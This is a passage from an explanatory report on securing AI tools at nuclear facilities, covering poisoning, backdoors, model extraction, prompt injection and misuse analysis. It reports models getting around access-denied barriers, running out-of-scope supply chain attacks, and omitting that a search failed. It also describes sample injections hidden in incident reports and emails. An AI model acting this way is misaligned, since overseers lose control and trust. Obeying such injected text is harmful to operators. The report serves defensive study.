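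To corrupt the training data, an adversary needs access to the people or systems that collect, label, store or supply it. El-Khatib and Madani identify maintenance data from vendors as one possible entry point. If a model keeps learning while in use, anyone who can influence its sensors may also influence its training. An insider could then change their own behaviour gradually, so that the model adjusts to each step.

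*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says that, for this kind of detector, corruption during training has been directly studied much less than evasion. The earlier work it cites on industrial systems focuses on models that keep learning in use, and does not fully cover contamination of the data that developers collect beforehand. An operator who freezes a model after training therefore avoids the better-studied form of corruption but is still exposed to contamination of the original training data. A frozen model may also do badly when conditions change, for example in snow if it was trained in summer.

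Signed records can protect the data after collection. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on poisoning a classifier for environmental sounds, combines digital signatures with a Merkle tree. A computer calculates a short fingerprint for each recording, then combines the fingerprints step by step into one, which the data's owner signs. If anyone later changes a recording, the recalculated final fingerprint will no longer match the signed one. The signature can't show whether the recording or its label was originally correct, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels against what happened at the site.

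*Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University, recommends tracking every change to the data and testing new data for anomalies before each update. It also advises developers to keep old versions of their models so that the site can recover from poisoning, as long as investigators can establish which version came before the corruption.

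### Backdoors and the companies that supply models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The altered model f′ gives the same outputs as an honest one on ordinary inputs:

f′(x) = f(x) for ordinary x, but f′(x with the trigger) = the output the adversary chose

Eggers and Sample give the example of a face-recognition system that works well unless someone wears a particular unobtrusive sticker, in which case it accepts that person as an employee. A test on 10,000 ordinary faces would give the same result with or without this backdoor. El-Khatib and Madani imagine a vendor's model that suppresses a safety alarm only when several sensors register specific values at once. The trigger in a radiation detector or an insider monitor could similarly be a rare pattern of readings or actions.

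To plant a backdoor, an adversary needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model. They could get it at the supplier, during a download or through an insider at the site. Comparing a downloaded file with the supplier's signed fingerprint reveals changes made during the download. It does not reveal a backdoor that was there when the supplier signed the file, because the fingerprints will match.

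Building a tool in-house doesn't remove this problem. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that developers often start with another organisation's base model and adjust it with their own data (fine-tuning). El-Khatib and Madani warn that a backdoor in the base model can survive fine-tuning because the model isn't fully retrained.

Spirito and colleagues are more hopeful about retraining. They recommend retraining models continuously before use, because this can remove a backdoor. They tested attacks and defences on a reactor data set called GPWR and on standard collections of small images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. The two views may differ because of how much of the model the retraining changes. Extensive retraining of a small classifier on trusted data could plausibly remove a backdoor that a light adjustment of a large base model would leave in place.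 On either view, retraining does not prove that a model is clean.

Spirito and colleagues also suggest monitoring a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In their early results, the weights of models with backdoors differed statistically from those of clean ones. This check is useful to a developer who has clean models for comparison. A site that buys a sealed product may not be able to see the weights, so it has to ask for the check in the contract.

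Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, say that a site needs to establish that nobody has compromised the training data or the model, but that a buyer of a commercial model may be unable to check the training data directly. The supply chain also includes the computing hardware and any data centre that runs the model. Changing supplier may not help, because different suppliers often depend on the same companies further down the chain. At the end of 2024, Nvidia held 70% to 90% of the market for AI chips. Case Lackner and Zarka conclude that operators can manage this risk but not eliminate it, and that how much to accept depends on what the tool does. An alarm filter at a plutonium store should have to meet a stricter standard than a document search tool.

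### Stealing the model or its training data

Model extraction means building a copy of a model by submitting inputs and recording the outputs. In the simplest case, a detector raises an alert whenever a single reading exceeds a secret limit between 0 and 100. An adversary who sees the results can locate the limit to within 0.1 in ten trials by halving the range each time. Copying a real model takes many more queries because it is far more complex, but the copy only has to match the original's outputs on the inputs that matter to the adversary.

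Extraction gives an adversary a copy of the model on which failed attempts set off no alarms, without degrading the original. El-Khatib and Madani describe an attacker who tests manipulations on a stolen copy until finding consistent blind spots, then uses them against the real system. For a perimeter camera, that could mean rehearsing an approach out of sight of the guards. If the tool is a commercial product on open sale, an adversary might not need to steal it.

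Spirito and colleagues call model extraction "very feasible". They found that it takes very limited knowledge of the original data and little knowledge of machine learning, partly because software can now automate much of model building. They also found few existing defences. Their main advice is to treat training data as highly sensitive and to control who can use it.

The outputs may also reveal information about the training data. In membership inference, the adversary tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Unusual confidence is a clue, because models often give more confident answers on examples they learned from. In model inversion, the adversary uses the outputs to reconstruct features of the training data. El-Khatib and Madani say such leaks could reveal a plant's operating rhythm, a reactor's load or the condition of its equipment. An adversary might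 also learn from an insider monitor whether a known incident was in its training data, and so whether the monitor is likely to recognise a similar one.

Anyone who queries a detection tool to learn how to deceive it needs to see its outputs, and more detailed outputs reduce the number of queries needed. An intruder at a fence learns only whether guards come, while an alarm-station operator may see the exact score of every event. A site can log queries, limit their number and show most users an alert without a score. Guards who check the highest-ranked alarms first need some form of score, but the site could show them the ranking without the exact numbers.

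### Keeping the tool offline

Eggers and Sample list five routes for cyberattacks on nuclear facilities: wired networks, wireless networks, portable media, insiders and the supply chain. An AI tool may be vulnerable through all of them. Running it on a computer with no outside connection closes the wired route from the internet, and disabling the computer's radio functions closes the wireless one. A remote adversary can then no longer query the model or alter its inputs over the network.

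Portable media become a bigger risk once the tool is offline, because staff have to carry in each update on a drive or maintenance laptop. Operators can disable unused ports and check every device that staff bring in. Taking the tool offline does little against insiders, some of whom have legitimate access to it and know which alarms their colleagues ignore.

Isolating a system from networks does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model on delivery. An offline camera still records the scene in front of it, so an attacker can trigger the backdoor with a sticker on somebody's face, or evade detection by altering the physical scene. The five routes describe ways into a site's computers, and an evaluator should add the sensor's view of the outside world to the list.

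Offline tools are also harder to maintain. El-Khatib and Madani note that very strict approval procedures can delay security updates to devices. Some AI systems need so much computing power that they depend on an outside data centre, so an operator who insists on isolation may have to choose a smaller model.

### How likely are these attacks?

In 2020, Eggers and Sample considered attacks on AI data and models possible but much less likely than simpler cyber or physical attacks. They found no study that ranked the risks. They expected AI-based attacks to become more likely and more frequent within three to ten years (2023 to 2030), as sites installed more AI and adversaries grew more sophisticated.

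Their companion study from the same month lists 19 ways in which machine learning can fail. Some need no adversary, as when a model fails because a camera is tilted. Sample and Eggers wrote that researchers had demonstrated all the attacks in academic settings, but that not all were viable in operation and none ranked above standard cybersecurity risks. This was expert judgement, and it makes sense because an adversary who can cut a camera's power cable, or who has a colleague's password, has little reason to calculate changes to pixels.

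Later experiments on spectra, CT images and reactor signals have reproduced several of these attacks, or the falsification that a defence must detect, on relevant kinds of data. They do not measure how often adversaries try such attacks or how often they would succeed against guards and several sensors at a working site. El-Khatib and Madani offer scenarios, not cases from nuclear plants. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because operators may keep incidents secret and a successful backdoor might look like an ordinary missed detection.

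Case Lackner and Zarka cite older field evidence that unsuitable parts get through the nuclear supply chain. A 1990 study by the US General Accounting Office found confirmed or suspected counterfeit or non-conforming parts at more than 60% of operating American nuclear plants. These parts were not AI models, and non-conforming parts are not necessarily the result of sabotage. But the finding makes it hard to assume that purchasing checks alone would stop a corrupted model.

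An operator can restrict access to training data, sign model files and keep old versions without knowing how likely the attacks are, because these controls also protect against ordinary theft and mistakes. Eggers and Sample note that properly securing data would prevent most of the less direct attacks. Adversarial training and independent sensors cost more, and whether they are worth the money depends on what an intruder could reach if the model failed.

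## What further risks do language models and agents bring?

An adversary can mislead a large language model (LLM) with an ordinary sentence, without calculating changes to pixels. When developers connect an LLM to other software, the text it reads can also lead it to take actions.

A fuel plant might use an assistant that can answer questions about incident reports and open maintenance tickets, which are requests for a technician to inspect or repair something. Employees and outside contractors write the reports.

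### How the assistant finds text and uses tools

An LLM doesn't know what is in the plant's reports, so the assistant has to look up the relevant ones each time. This usually takes four steps:

1. Software splits the reports into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When an employee asks a question, the software turns the question into a similar list and compares it with the others.
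3. The software copies the closest passages, perhaps five out of 20,000, into the LLM's input next to the question.
4. The LLM writes an answer from that input.

A common way to compare two lists is to scale them to the same length, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. If the question's list is (0.8, 0.6), a passage with the list (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while one with (0.6, −0.8) scores zero. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more. A high score means the passage covers a similar topic, but the passage may still be false, out of date or something the person asking is not allowed to see.

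An agent is an LLM that can call tools, which are other programs. To open a ticket, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the pump and the fault. Ordinary software carries out the request and copies the result into the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request. Because every request passes through ordinary software, developers can program it to refuse some requests, whatever the model writes.

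### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text. The model is trained to recognize which parts to obey, but this training sometimes fails. For example, a contractor could add a line to a report instructing any AI assistant that reads it to leave out earlier faults in a particular camera. The line would have no effect until somebody asked a question that led the system to retrieve the report, perhaps years later.

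*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one example, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

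The competition made attacks easier than usual, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a real attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the task. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

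A site might use a second LLM to check the first, but the same attack may work on both. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. One attack template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker. In the company's internal test, the share of injection attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, also tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, against 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's 8.5% was the rate per attempt, so the two figures aren't comparable.

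Testing a new model against a fixed collection of attacks may also overstate its security, because an adaptive attacker would study that model and write new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defences previously reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

Ordinary software flaws can make prompt injection more dangerous. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and got past the product's protections about half the time. The flaws, which a test of the language model alone would have missed, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the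 agent could access during that session.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that chooses actions. At the fuel plant, a model with no tools could read each report and return only an equipment number and a fault code. Ordinary software would check both against approved lists and draft the ticket. With 400 pieces of equipment and 12 codes, a hijacked model could trigger only 4,800 different tickets, none of which could send a document to anyone. The model could still name the wrong pump, and the technician would lose the explanation an LLM could have written.

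### Sensitive information and harmless documents

Suppose most staff at a plant are allowed to read three documents. A maintenance ticket records that a camera is waiting for a part, a shift notice shows that a patrol is shorter this week, and a delivery form gives the date of a shipment. None is very sensitive alone, but together they could show when and where the plant is least able to detect a theft. Combining harmless documents to produce sensitive information is called aggregation.

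A patient clerk could always have done this by hand, but the assistant can do it in seconds, perhaps for an employee who asks an innocent question about the week's work and then pastes the answer into an email.

Labelling documents one by one doesn't solve the problem. An archive of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, so nobody can review every combination. The plant can instead decide which kinds of information should stay apart, such as equipment faults, guard schedules and material movements, and store them in separate collections that the tool cannot search together to answer a single question. A security manager who needs all three would have to search each collection separately or get special access.

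A simpler leak happens when the assistant can read files that the person asking is not allowed to see. A developer might give the assistant access to the whole archive and add a filter that checks the final answer. By the time the filter runs, the restricted passage is already in the model's input. The model might paraphrase it, translate it or reveal the important fact by answering "yes", and the filter would have to recognise each form. An injected instruction could also make the agent copy the passage into a ticket before it produces an answer for the filter to check.

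The software should therefore apply access rights at retrieval, checking what the employee is allowed to read before it copies any passage, so that the model never receives restricted text. This protection fails if developers have also trained the model on restricted documents, or if the labels are wrong. The software also has to use current permissions, so that someone who changes jobs loses access. Even perfect access rights can't prevent aggregation by someone who is allowed to read every document involved.

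Tickets need another check because a technician who reads one may have fewer access rights than the person who asked the question. If a security manager's question leads the assistant to quote a restricted report in a ticket, a contractor without access to that report might read the quote. The software should show the ticket only to people who are allowed to see all the material the model used to write it.

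Telling a model to respect access limits gives much weaker protection than enforcing them. OpenAI tested how its models responded to barriers, such as access-denied errors, in simulated workplaces. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the models.

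### False statements that staff accept as fact

LLMs sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Giving the model the relevant passages helps, but it may still confuse two valves or connect a fault with the wrong contractor. Retrieval can also miss relevant documents. If the software finds only seven of eight reports about a faulty door sensor, the summary can be incomplete even though every sentence in it is correct. An answer that there were no earlier incidents is especially hard to check because the employee has no source passage to open.

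A model's answer may also omit that the model couldn't search at all. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem about ten times as often as Astra. Astra is a large improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how often it still fails.

A report may also be false because its author lied. A contractor who never inspected a seal can write that he did, and the assistant will repeat the claim in its summary. Defences against prompt injection won't catch this because the report contains no instruction. The plant has to compare the claim with evidence the contractor doesn't control, such as the door record for the room containing the seal.

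If 2% of an assistant's summaries contain a serious error and staff read 50 a day, they will meet about one such error a day. Opening every source passage would catch some of these errors, but if that takes as long as reading the original reports, the assistant saves no time. In guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*, the US National Security Agency and its international partners list hallucinations and over-reliance among the risks, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their own skills.

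### Actions beyond the authorised scope

An agent can exceed its task even when nobody attacks it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in simulated security exercises before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The exercises made supply chain attacks possible, which corrupt software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

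In testing, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the simulation touched no live systems. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, adds that the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

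Astra often requested permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never requested permission. At the fuel plant, it would be safer for the software to hold each ticket until a named person accepts it than to send the model a reply to interpret.

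OpenAI's own tests seem to suggest the opposite. In one, the company gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this test covered only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

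Both sets of results can be correct, because the models faced different tasks and different opportunities to misbehave. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, cites another AISI result for Astra, a rate of up to 12% in tests where it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. The rate varies so much between tests that none of these figures can replace a test of the agent a site plans to use.

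The 29.2% finding shows that written limits can fail without an attacker. It is not the chance that a ticket assistant would attack anything, since a ticket assistant has no hacking task and should have no hacking tools. Changing supplier may not help. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes attempted a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. AISI has also investigated an unsanctioned supply chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Cyber Security 360's *GPT-6 Astra e l'attacco alla supply chain* (2026) argues that security therefore needs controls that don't depend on the model following instructions.

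Limiting network access is one such control, and it matters more as models become better at hacking. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the task easier. Even so, an agent that can reach only the report archive and the ticket software has far fewer ways to cause harm than one on the plant's general network.

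### How much should the assistant be allowed to do?

A trust boundary is a point where information or a request passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The fuel plant's assistant has at least four.

| Boundary | What can go wrong | Check that doesn't rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Report author to archive | A false report or a hidden instruction | Record who wrote each report and treat its text as untrusted |
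| Archive to model | A restricted passage reaches the wrong person | Check the employee's access rights before copying the passage |
| Model to ticket software | A wrong, malicious or excessive request | Accept only listed equipment and actions, and limit the number of tickets |
| Ticket to technician | A leak, or work that weakens security | Restrict who can read the ticket, and confirm risky work with the control room |

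If an outside company runs the model, a fifth boundary lies between the plant and that company, and the plant has to decide which documents may cross it.

With read-only access, the assistant can answer questions but can't open tickets. An injected instruction might still make it leave out a report, but a person has to act on the answer before anything happens to the equipment. Read-only access must also rule out less obvious ways to send information, such as fetching a web page with plant data included in the requested address.

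With human approval, the assistant drafts tickets and an employee accepts or rejects them. Suppose it drafts 200 a day and one in 1,000 would cause harm. Without review, a harmful ticket would go through about every five days. A reviewer who catches 80% of them would let one through about every 25 days. But at one minute per ticket, reviewing takes more than three hours a day, and a tired reviewer who catches only 20% would let one through roughly every six days. The reviewer should see the exact request and the passages it was based on, not just the model's summary, because a hijacked agent can hide what it has done, as the competition showed.

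Letting the model decide when to ask for approval is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI tested a policy that told models when to stop and ask the user, using deliberately difficult simulated office work. With the policy, unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy did not appear to reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go), which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

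With full autonomy, the assistant opens every ticket immediately, without approval. The harm this can do depends on the work each ticket starts. A mistaken request to inspect a pump wastes an hour, while a mistaken order to take a perimeter camera out of service could leave part of the fence unwatched. The plant could let the assistant open inspection requests by itself but require approval for any work that disables equipment. It should not let the assistant close tickets, because closing one before the fault is fixed would hide the fault.

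### The benefits and the experts' doubts

The ability to combine documents creates the aggregation problem, but it is also one of the best reasons to use an assistant. Three shifts might each report a sticking door months apart, and only someone who sees all three reports would suspect tampering. The national-laboratory specialists whom Baweja and colleagues consulted thought AI could find patterns across data sources that no single source would show. Some favoured using it to summarise documents, and one suggested connecting plant equipment to an LLM so that operators and managers could ask questions about the plant as a whole.

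Other specialists doubted that LLMs were useful or accurate enough. One wanted the models tested on the specific security tasks before use, and another warned against models that a hostile country might have trained. Using LLMs to write training material or exercise scenarios within the US programme seemed more practical than installing them in partner countries, where infrastructure, security and maintenance could cause problems.

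The specialists gave these views in 2025. OpenAI's results suggest that models have since become more accurate and harder to hijack, so false answers may now be somewhat less of a concern. Better models do not solve the problems of infrastructure and maintenance. None of the measurements above comes from a nuclear site, so the specialists' request for tests on nuclear security tasks still applies.

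A read-only assistant that retrieves only information the user is allowed to see could already be worth a trial at the fuel plant, if staff check its answers before relying on them. The case for letting an agent control equipment is much weaker. Digital Watch reports that experts do not think AI can currently be trusted to make independent safety decisions in operational technology, where the margin for error is much smaller than in office systems.

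## How could a protective tool be misused by people who gain access to it?

A protective tool can be misused even when it works as intended. A program that finds the weakest route into a plant gives the same correct answer to a security manager and to an employee planning a theft. An attack, by contrast, makes a tool do something its owner didn't intend, such as miss an intruder or leak a document. An attack can also lead to misuse. Someone who steals an analyst's password has attacked the login, and any use they then make of the program is misuse.

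The evaluator has to ask who could get hold of the tool or the information in it, and what they could then do that they can't do already. Accuracy tests won't reveal the risk of misuse, because a more accurate tool is also more useful to someone who steals it.

### Working out who gains what

A misuse analysis has four steps:

1. List what the tool can do and what information it holds, including logs, saved results, backups and alert thresholds.
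2. List everyone who can reach each item. Besides the regular users, this may include managers, computer administrators, the supplier's engineers and anyone who could steal an account or a laptop.
3. Work out what each person would gain.
4. Choose a restriction that removes the gain, then check that legitimate users can still do their work and that the restriction hasn't given someone else access.

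For the third step:

gain = what the person can do with the tool and all their other means − what they can do with the other means alone

A guard who has patrolled the fence for ten years gains little from a map of its cameras, but a cleaner who has worked in only one building may gain a lot. The formula includes the other means in both halves because a tool may supply the one fact missing from a thief's plan.

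An evaluator can sometimes measure how much a tool would help someone who misuses it. Two similar groups of employees could look for eight weaknesses planted in a mock site, one group with the tool and the other with only their normal access. If the first group finds six and the second finds two, the tool has added four. If the first group finds only three with a restricted version of the tool, the restriction has removed most of the gain. With groups this small, luck may strongly affect the result, so the evaluator should repeat the exercise with different people.

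### A simulator of the site's weaknesses

In 2020, Eggers and Sample expected future tools to combine data from sensors, vehicles and maps into a model of a facility's defences, weaknesses and ability to respond. Analysts could run simulated attacks on the model and strengthen whatever failed. The software might also coordinate guards and police during a real event.

Most of what a thief could gain from such a simulator is in the site's data, such as detection rates and guard response times, and in the saved results. The program alone reveals little about any particular plant, so the operator can store it separately from the data and results. If the software crashes and the supplier asks for a copy of the site file, the operator can send a file for an invented site that causes the same crash.

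Ordinary users may be able to work out detailed results that the tool hides from them. Suppose a building designer can see only the site's overall score, which equals the score of its weakest route, but can test improvements to any of eight zones. Improving four zones at once raises the score only if the weakest route passes through one of them, so the designer can locate it in three runs by halving the list each time. To prevent this, the operator could let designers test changes only to the building they are working on, limit the number of runs, and have someone outside the team read the log.

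Analysts who need the full results could work on an isolated computer with a second person present. This would slow them down, which is acceptable during planning but not during an attack. If the same software coordinates the response, it can show guards the live positions of people and vehicles without giving them access to the ranking of weak routes.

### A search tool for public information

Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can collect from public sources, such as company websites, regulatory records and social media. Eggers and Sample describe a 2018 US government alert about Russian hacking. Attackers appear to have downloaded a small photo from a company's website that, when enlarged, showed the models and status of its control equipment. An operator can use a search tool to find such a photo before an adversary does. Eggers and Sample advise operators who find sensitive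 information to assume that adversaries may already have it, so taking the photo down is not enough.

Restricting the search function would achieve little, since outsiders can get similar tools free or for a modest price. The operator's saved findings need more protection. An outsider may collect 100 claims about a plant without knowing which are true, but the operator's staff do know. Once they have marked the ten that are both true and serious, their report is far more useful to an attacker than the search that produced it. The operator should keep the marked findings separate from the search tool, limit who can read them, and delete each one when staff have dealt with it. The list of searches also needs protection, because an outside company that hosts the tool could learn from it what the operator is worried about.

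### What does an attacker gain beyond general-purpose AI?

The other means in the formula now include chatbots that can read thousands of pages. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) examines how they might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. The VCDNP report draws on two online meetings between nuclear security experts and AI companies, in July and October 2025, and on further consultations. It considers only very serious attacks, such as the theft of at least 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium.

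An attack involves choosing a target, planning and execution. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two. Much information about nuclear facilities is public, but most people would find it too long and technical to use without AI. A model might combine documents, infer redacted information and identify an assumption that the site's own analysts never examined. It would help less with execution, because an attack on the highest-risk facilities would probably still require someone to get inside.

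Some of the experts doubted how much the newest models add, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. The meetings could not settle this because nobody compared people planning with and without a model, so the report offers informed opinion about the gain, not a measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an AI industry body that took part in the project, similarly describes AI as a possible accelerant of existing threats, not the source of entirely new ones.

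Both publications exclude the weaknesses of AI tools installed at nuclear facilities, but their reasoning helps set the baseline for a misuse analysis. If a chatbot can already find and combine a plant's public documents, the operator's search tool gives a thief little extra. But the simulator contains unpublished guard response times that a chatbot doesn't have, so it remains just as valuable to a thief. It may even become more valuable, because the thief can ask a chatbot to combine a stolen file with public information. The baseline changes with each new model, so the evaluator has to repeat the comparison.

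An operator also can't count on AI companies to refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, as Case Lackner and Kara point out, easily disable its safeguards. This is one reason they conclude that managing the risk will fall disproportionately to the nuclear security community. The Frontier Model Forum funded the workshops, and this conclusion is convenient for its members, but the point about open-weight models holds regardless. Case Lackner and Kara also give AI companies some responsibilities, such as preventing their models from reconstructing unpublished facility layouts.

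### An insider monitor in the wrong hands

An insider monitor holds information about people as well as about the site. This gives many more people a reason to misuse it.

| Person | Possible gain | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with a grudge | A record of one employee's movements and mistakes | Allow searches by name only for an open case, with a second person's approval |
| Monitoring analyst planning a theft | Knowledge of what raises an alert, and the power to close their own | Have a separate team handle alerts about analysts |
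| Computer administrator | The ability to copy or delete records | Keep a second log that administrators cannot change |
| Supplier's engineer | Staff data seen during maintenance | Use invented records for testing and supervise work on the real system |
| Outsider with a stolen account | Names of employees in debt or angry with their employer, whom they might recruit or blackmail | Collect less, delete it sooner and block bulk downloads |

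Once a thief has copied the database, permissions and approvals no longer protect the people in it. Only information that was never collected, or was deleted before the theft, is still protected.

The monitor could also show analysts a number instead of a name until a second person agrees that an alert deserves investigation. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 employees and about 51 alerts, analysts would then see at most 51 names. This kind of protection can later be removed. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 sources, describes monitoring software at the bank Barclays that at first gave managers anonymous data and later let them track individuals. It also describes handheld scanners in Amazon's French warehouses that were ordinary work equipment until the company began using them to measure how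 fast each person worked, and the French data protection authority fined it €32 million.

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to new purposes. A misuse analysis done at installation will not cover it, so the operator should repeat the analysis before adding a data source, group of users or purpose.

### The Pacific Northwest insider-threat study

The most detailed published treatment of these risks for nuclear sites is the 2025 insider-threat study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Baweja and colleagues worked in four phases:

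1. They reviewed research papers, government reports and commercial products, and noted whether each use of AI would help to prevent insider threats, to detect and respond to them, or both.
2. They tried several ways of grouping the uses and settled on six categories.
3. Team members separately assessed the risks of each category against seven principles from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then discussed their differences until they agreed.
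4. They wrote guidance for each category, including what a site needs before it starts and a checklist.

The seven principles are accountability, fairness, privacy, security against abuse, explainability, safety and performance. Every checklist has a row for each principle, with a concern and an organisational process to manage it. The table gives one concern from each checklist.

| Category | What the tools do | One concern | Process to manage it |
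|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | Match faces and papers during background checks | Unauthorised searches | Permissions tied to a person's job, and audit logs |
| Trustworthiness | Score people or flag problems in their records | Bias in historical records | Standard rules for judging each flag in context |
| Behaviour observation | Flag unusual movements or computer use | Harassment or retribution | Independent oversight of who is watched |
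| Impairment detection | Look for signs of fatigue, alcohol or drugs | False allegations made through the system | Confirmation by a different method |
| Access control and patrolling | Open doors, screen bags, run patrol robots | Adversaries who target the system | Overlapping controls and outside penetration tests |
| Material accounting | Flag unusual transactions | Records that reveal what individual employees did | Separation from personnel evaluation |

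The checklists turn broad principles into tasks a site can assign. They also cover misuse that a purely technical review might overlook, such as an employee using an impairment detector to get a colleague into trouble. But the team tested no tools and did not study whether sites that follow the checklists have fewer problems. A row may require "manageable" false-alarm rates without giving a number, so two sites could complete the same checklist and reach opposite decisions. In what looks like an editing mistake, the guidance for material accounting ends with the takeaways for access control, repeated word for word, including advice about backup authentication.

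Baweja and colleagues warn that their list of risks is incomplete and will soon be out of date, and that each site needs its own assessment. They suggest introducing tools in stages, according to a site's readiness. Identity verification can build on established commercial products, while behaviour observation needs much more preparation, starting with defining normal behaviour at that site.

Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because data is scarce and an innocent person can lose their job over a wrong prediction. AI should only supply information to professionals, who then decide whether to trust someone.

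This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The trustworthiness category includes software that scores "a person's likelihood to be of concern", which is effectively a prediction, even if a human signs the final decision. Baweja and colleagues see some promise in such scores because lenders use similar methods to judge borrowers. However, lenders can learn from many people who failed to repay, whereas a nuclear site may never have had a known thief. The study does advise particular suspicion of personnel risk scores, and notes that software that identifies specific issues is easier to evaluate because someone can check whether it was right.

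One practical test for any alert is whether an investigator could check it today. An investigator could check "This badge opened a store at 3 a.m. and its owner was not on shift" because it describes something that would already have happened, but could not check a prediction such as "This person is 82% likely to steal."

### When harm to staff also weakens security

Careless monitoring is likely to produce false accusations. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 385 computer logs, four of which contained insider threats. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found all four but also flagged 39 harmless logs, so only 9% of its alerts were correct. In a control run with no threats, it flagged 45 logs.

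A tool can score well and still put many innocent people under review. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, compared several models using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of threats found with the share of alerts that are correct. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 for their final verdicts. But in reaching them, DeepSeek had wrongly flagged 2.1% of ordinary activity and escalated three people for review, while Llama had wrongly flagged 81.3% and escalated 41. Newer models may do better, but a buyer should still ask how many innocent people a tool will put under review, because F1 alone does not show this.

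False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. Baweja and colleagues warn that behaviour monitors may treat cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as suspicious, and that impairment detectors may react to medical conditions. Suppose 500 of a company's 5,000 employees work nights, and a monitor wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.55% of everyone else. Each group then produces about 25 false alerts. The overall false-alarm rate is only about 1%, but investigators spend half their time on a tenth of the staff, who are no more likely to be thieves, and have less time to catch an insider on the day shift. The evaluator can find this imbalance only by calculating error rates for each group separately.

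Some other harms to staff weaken security more directly:

- If an impairment detector mistakes a guard's illness for drunkenness and the site sends him home, his post may be empty.
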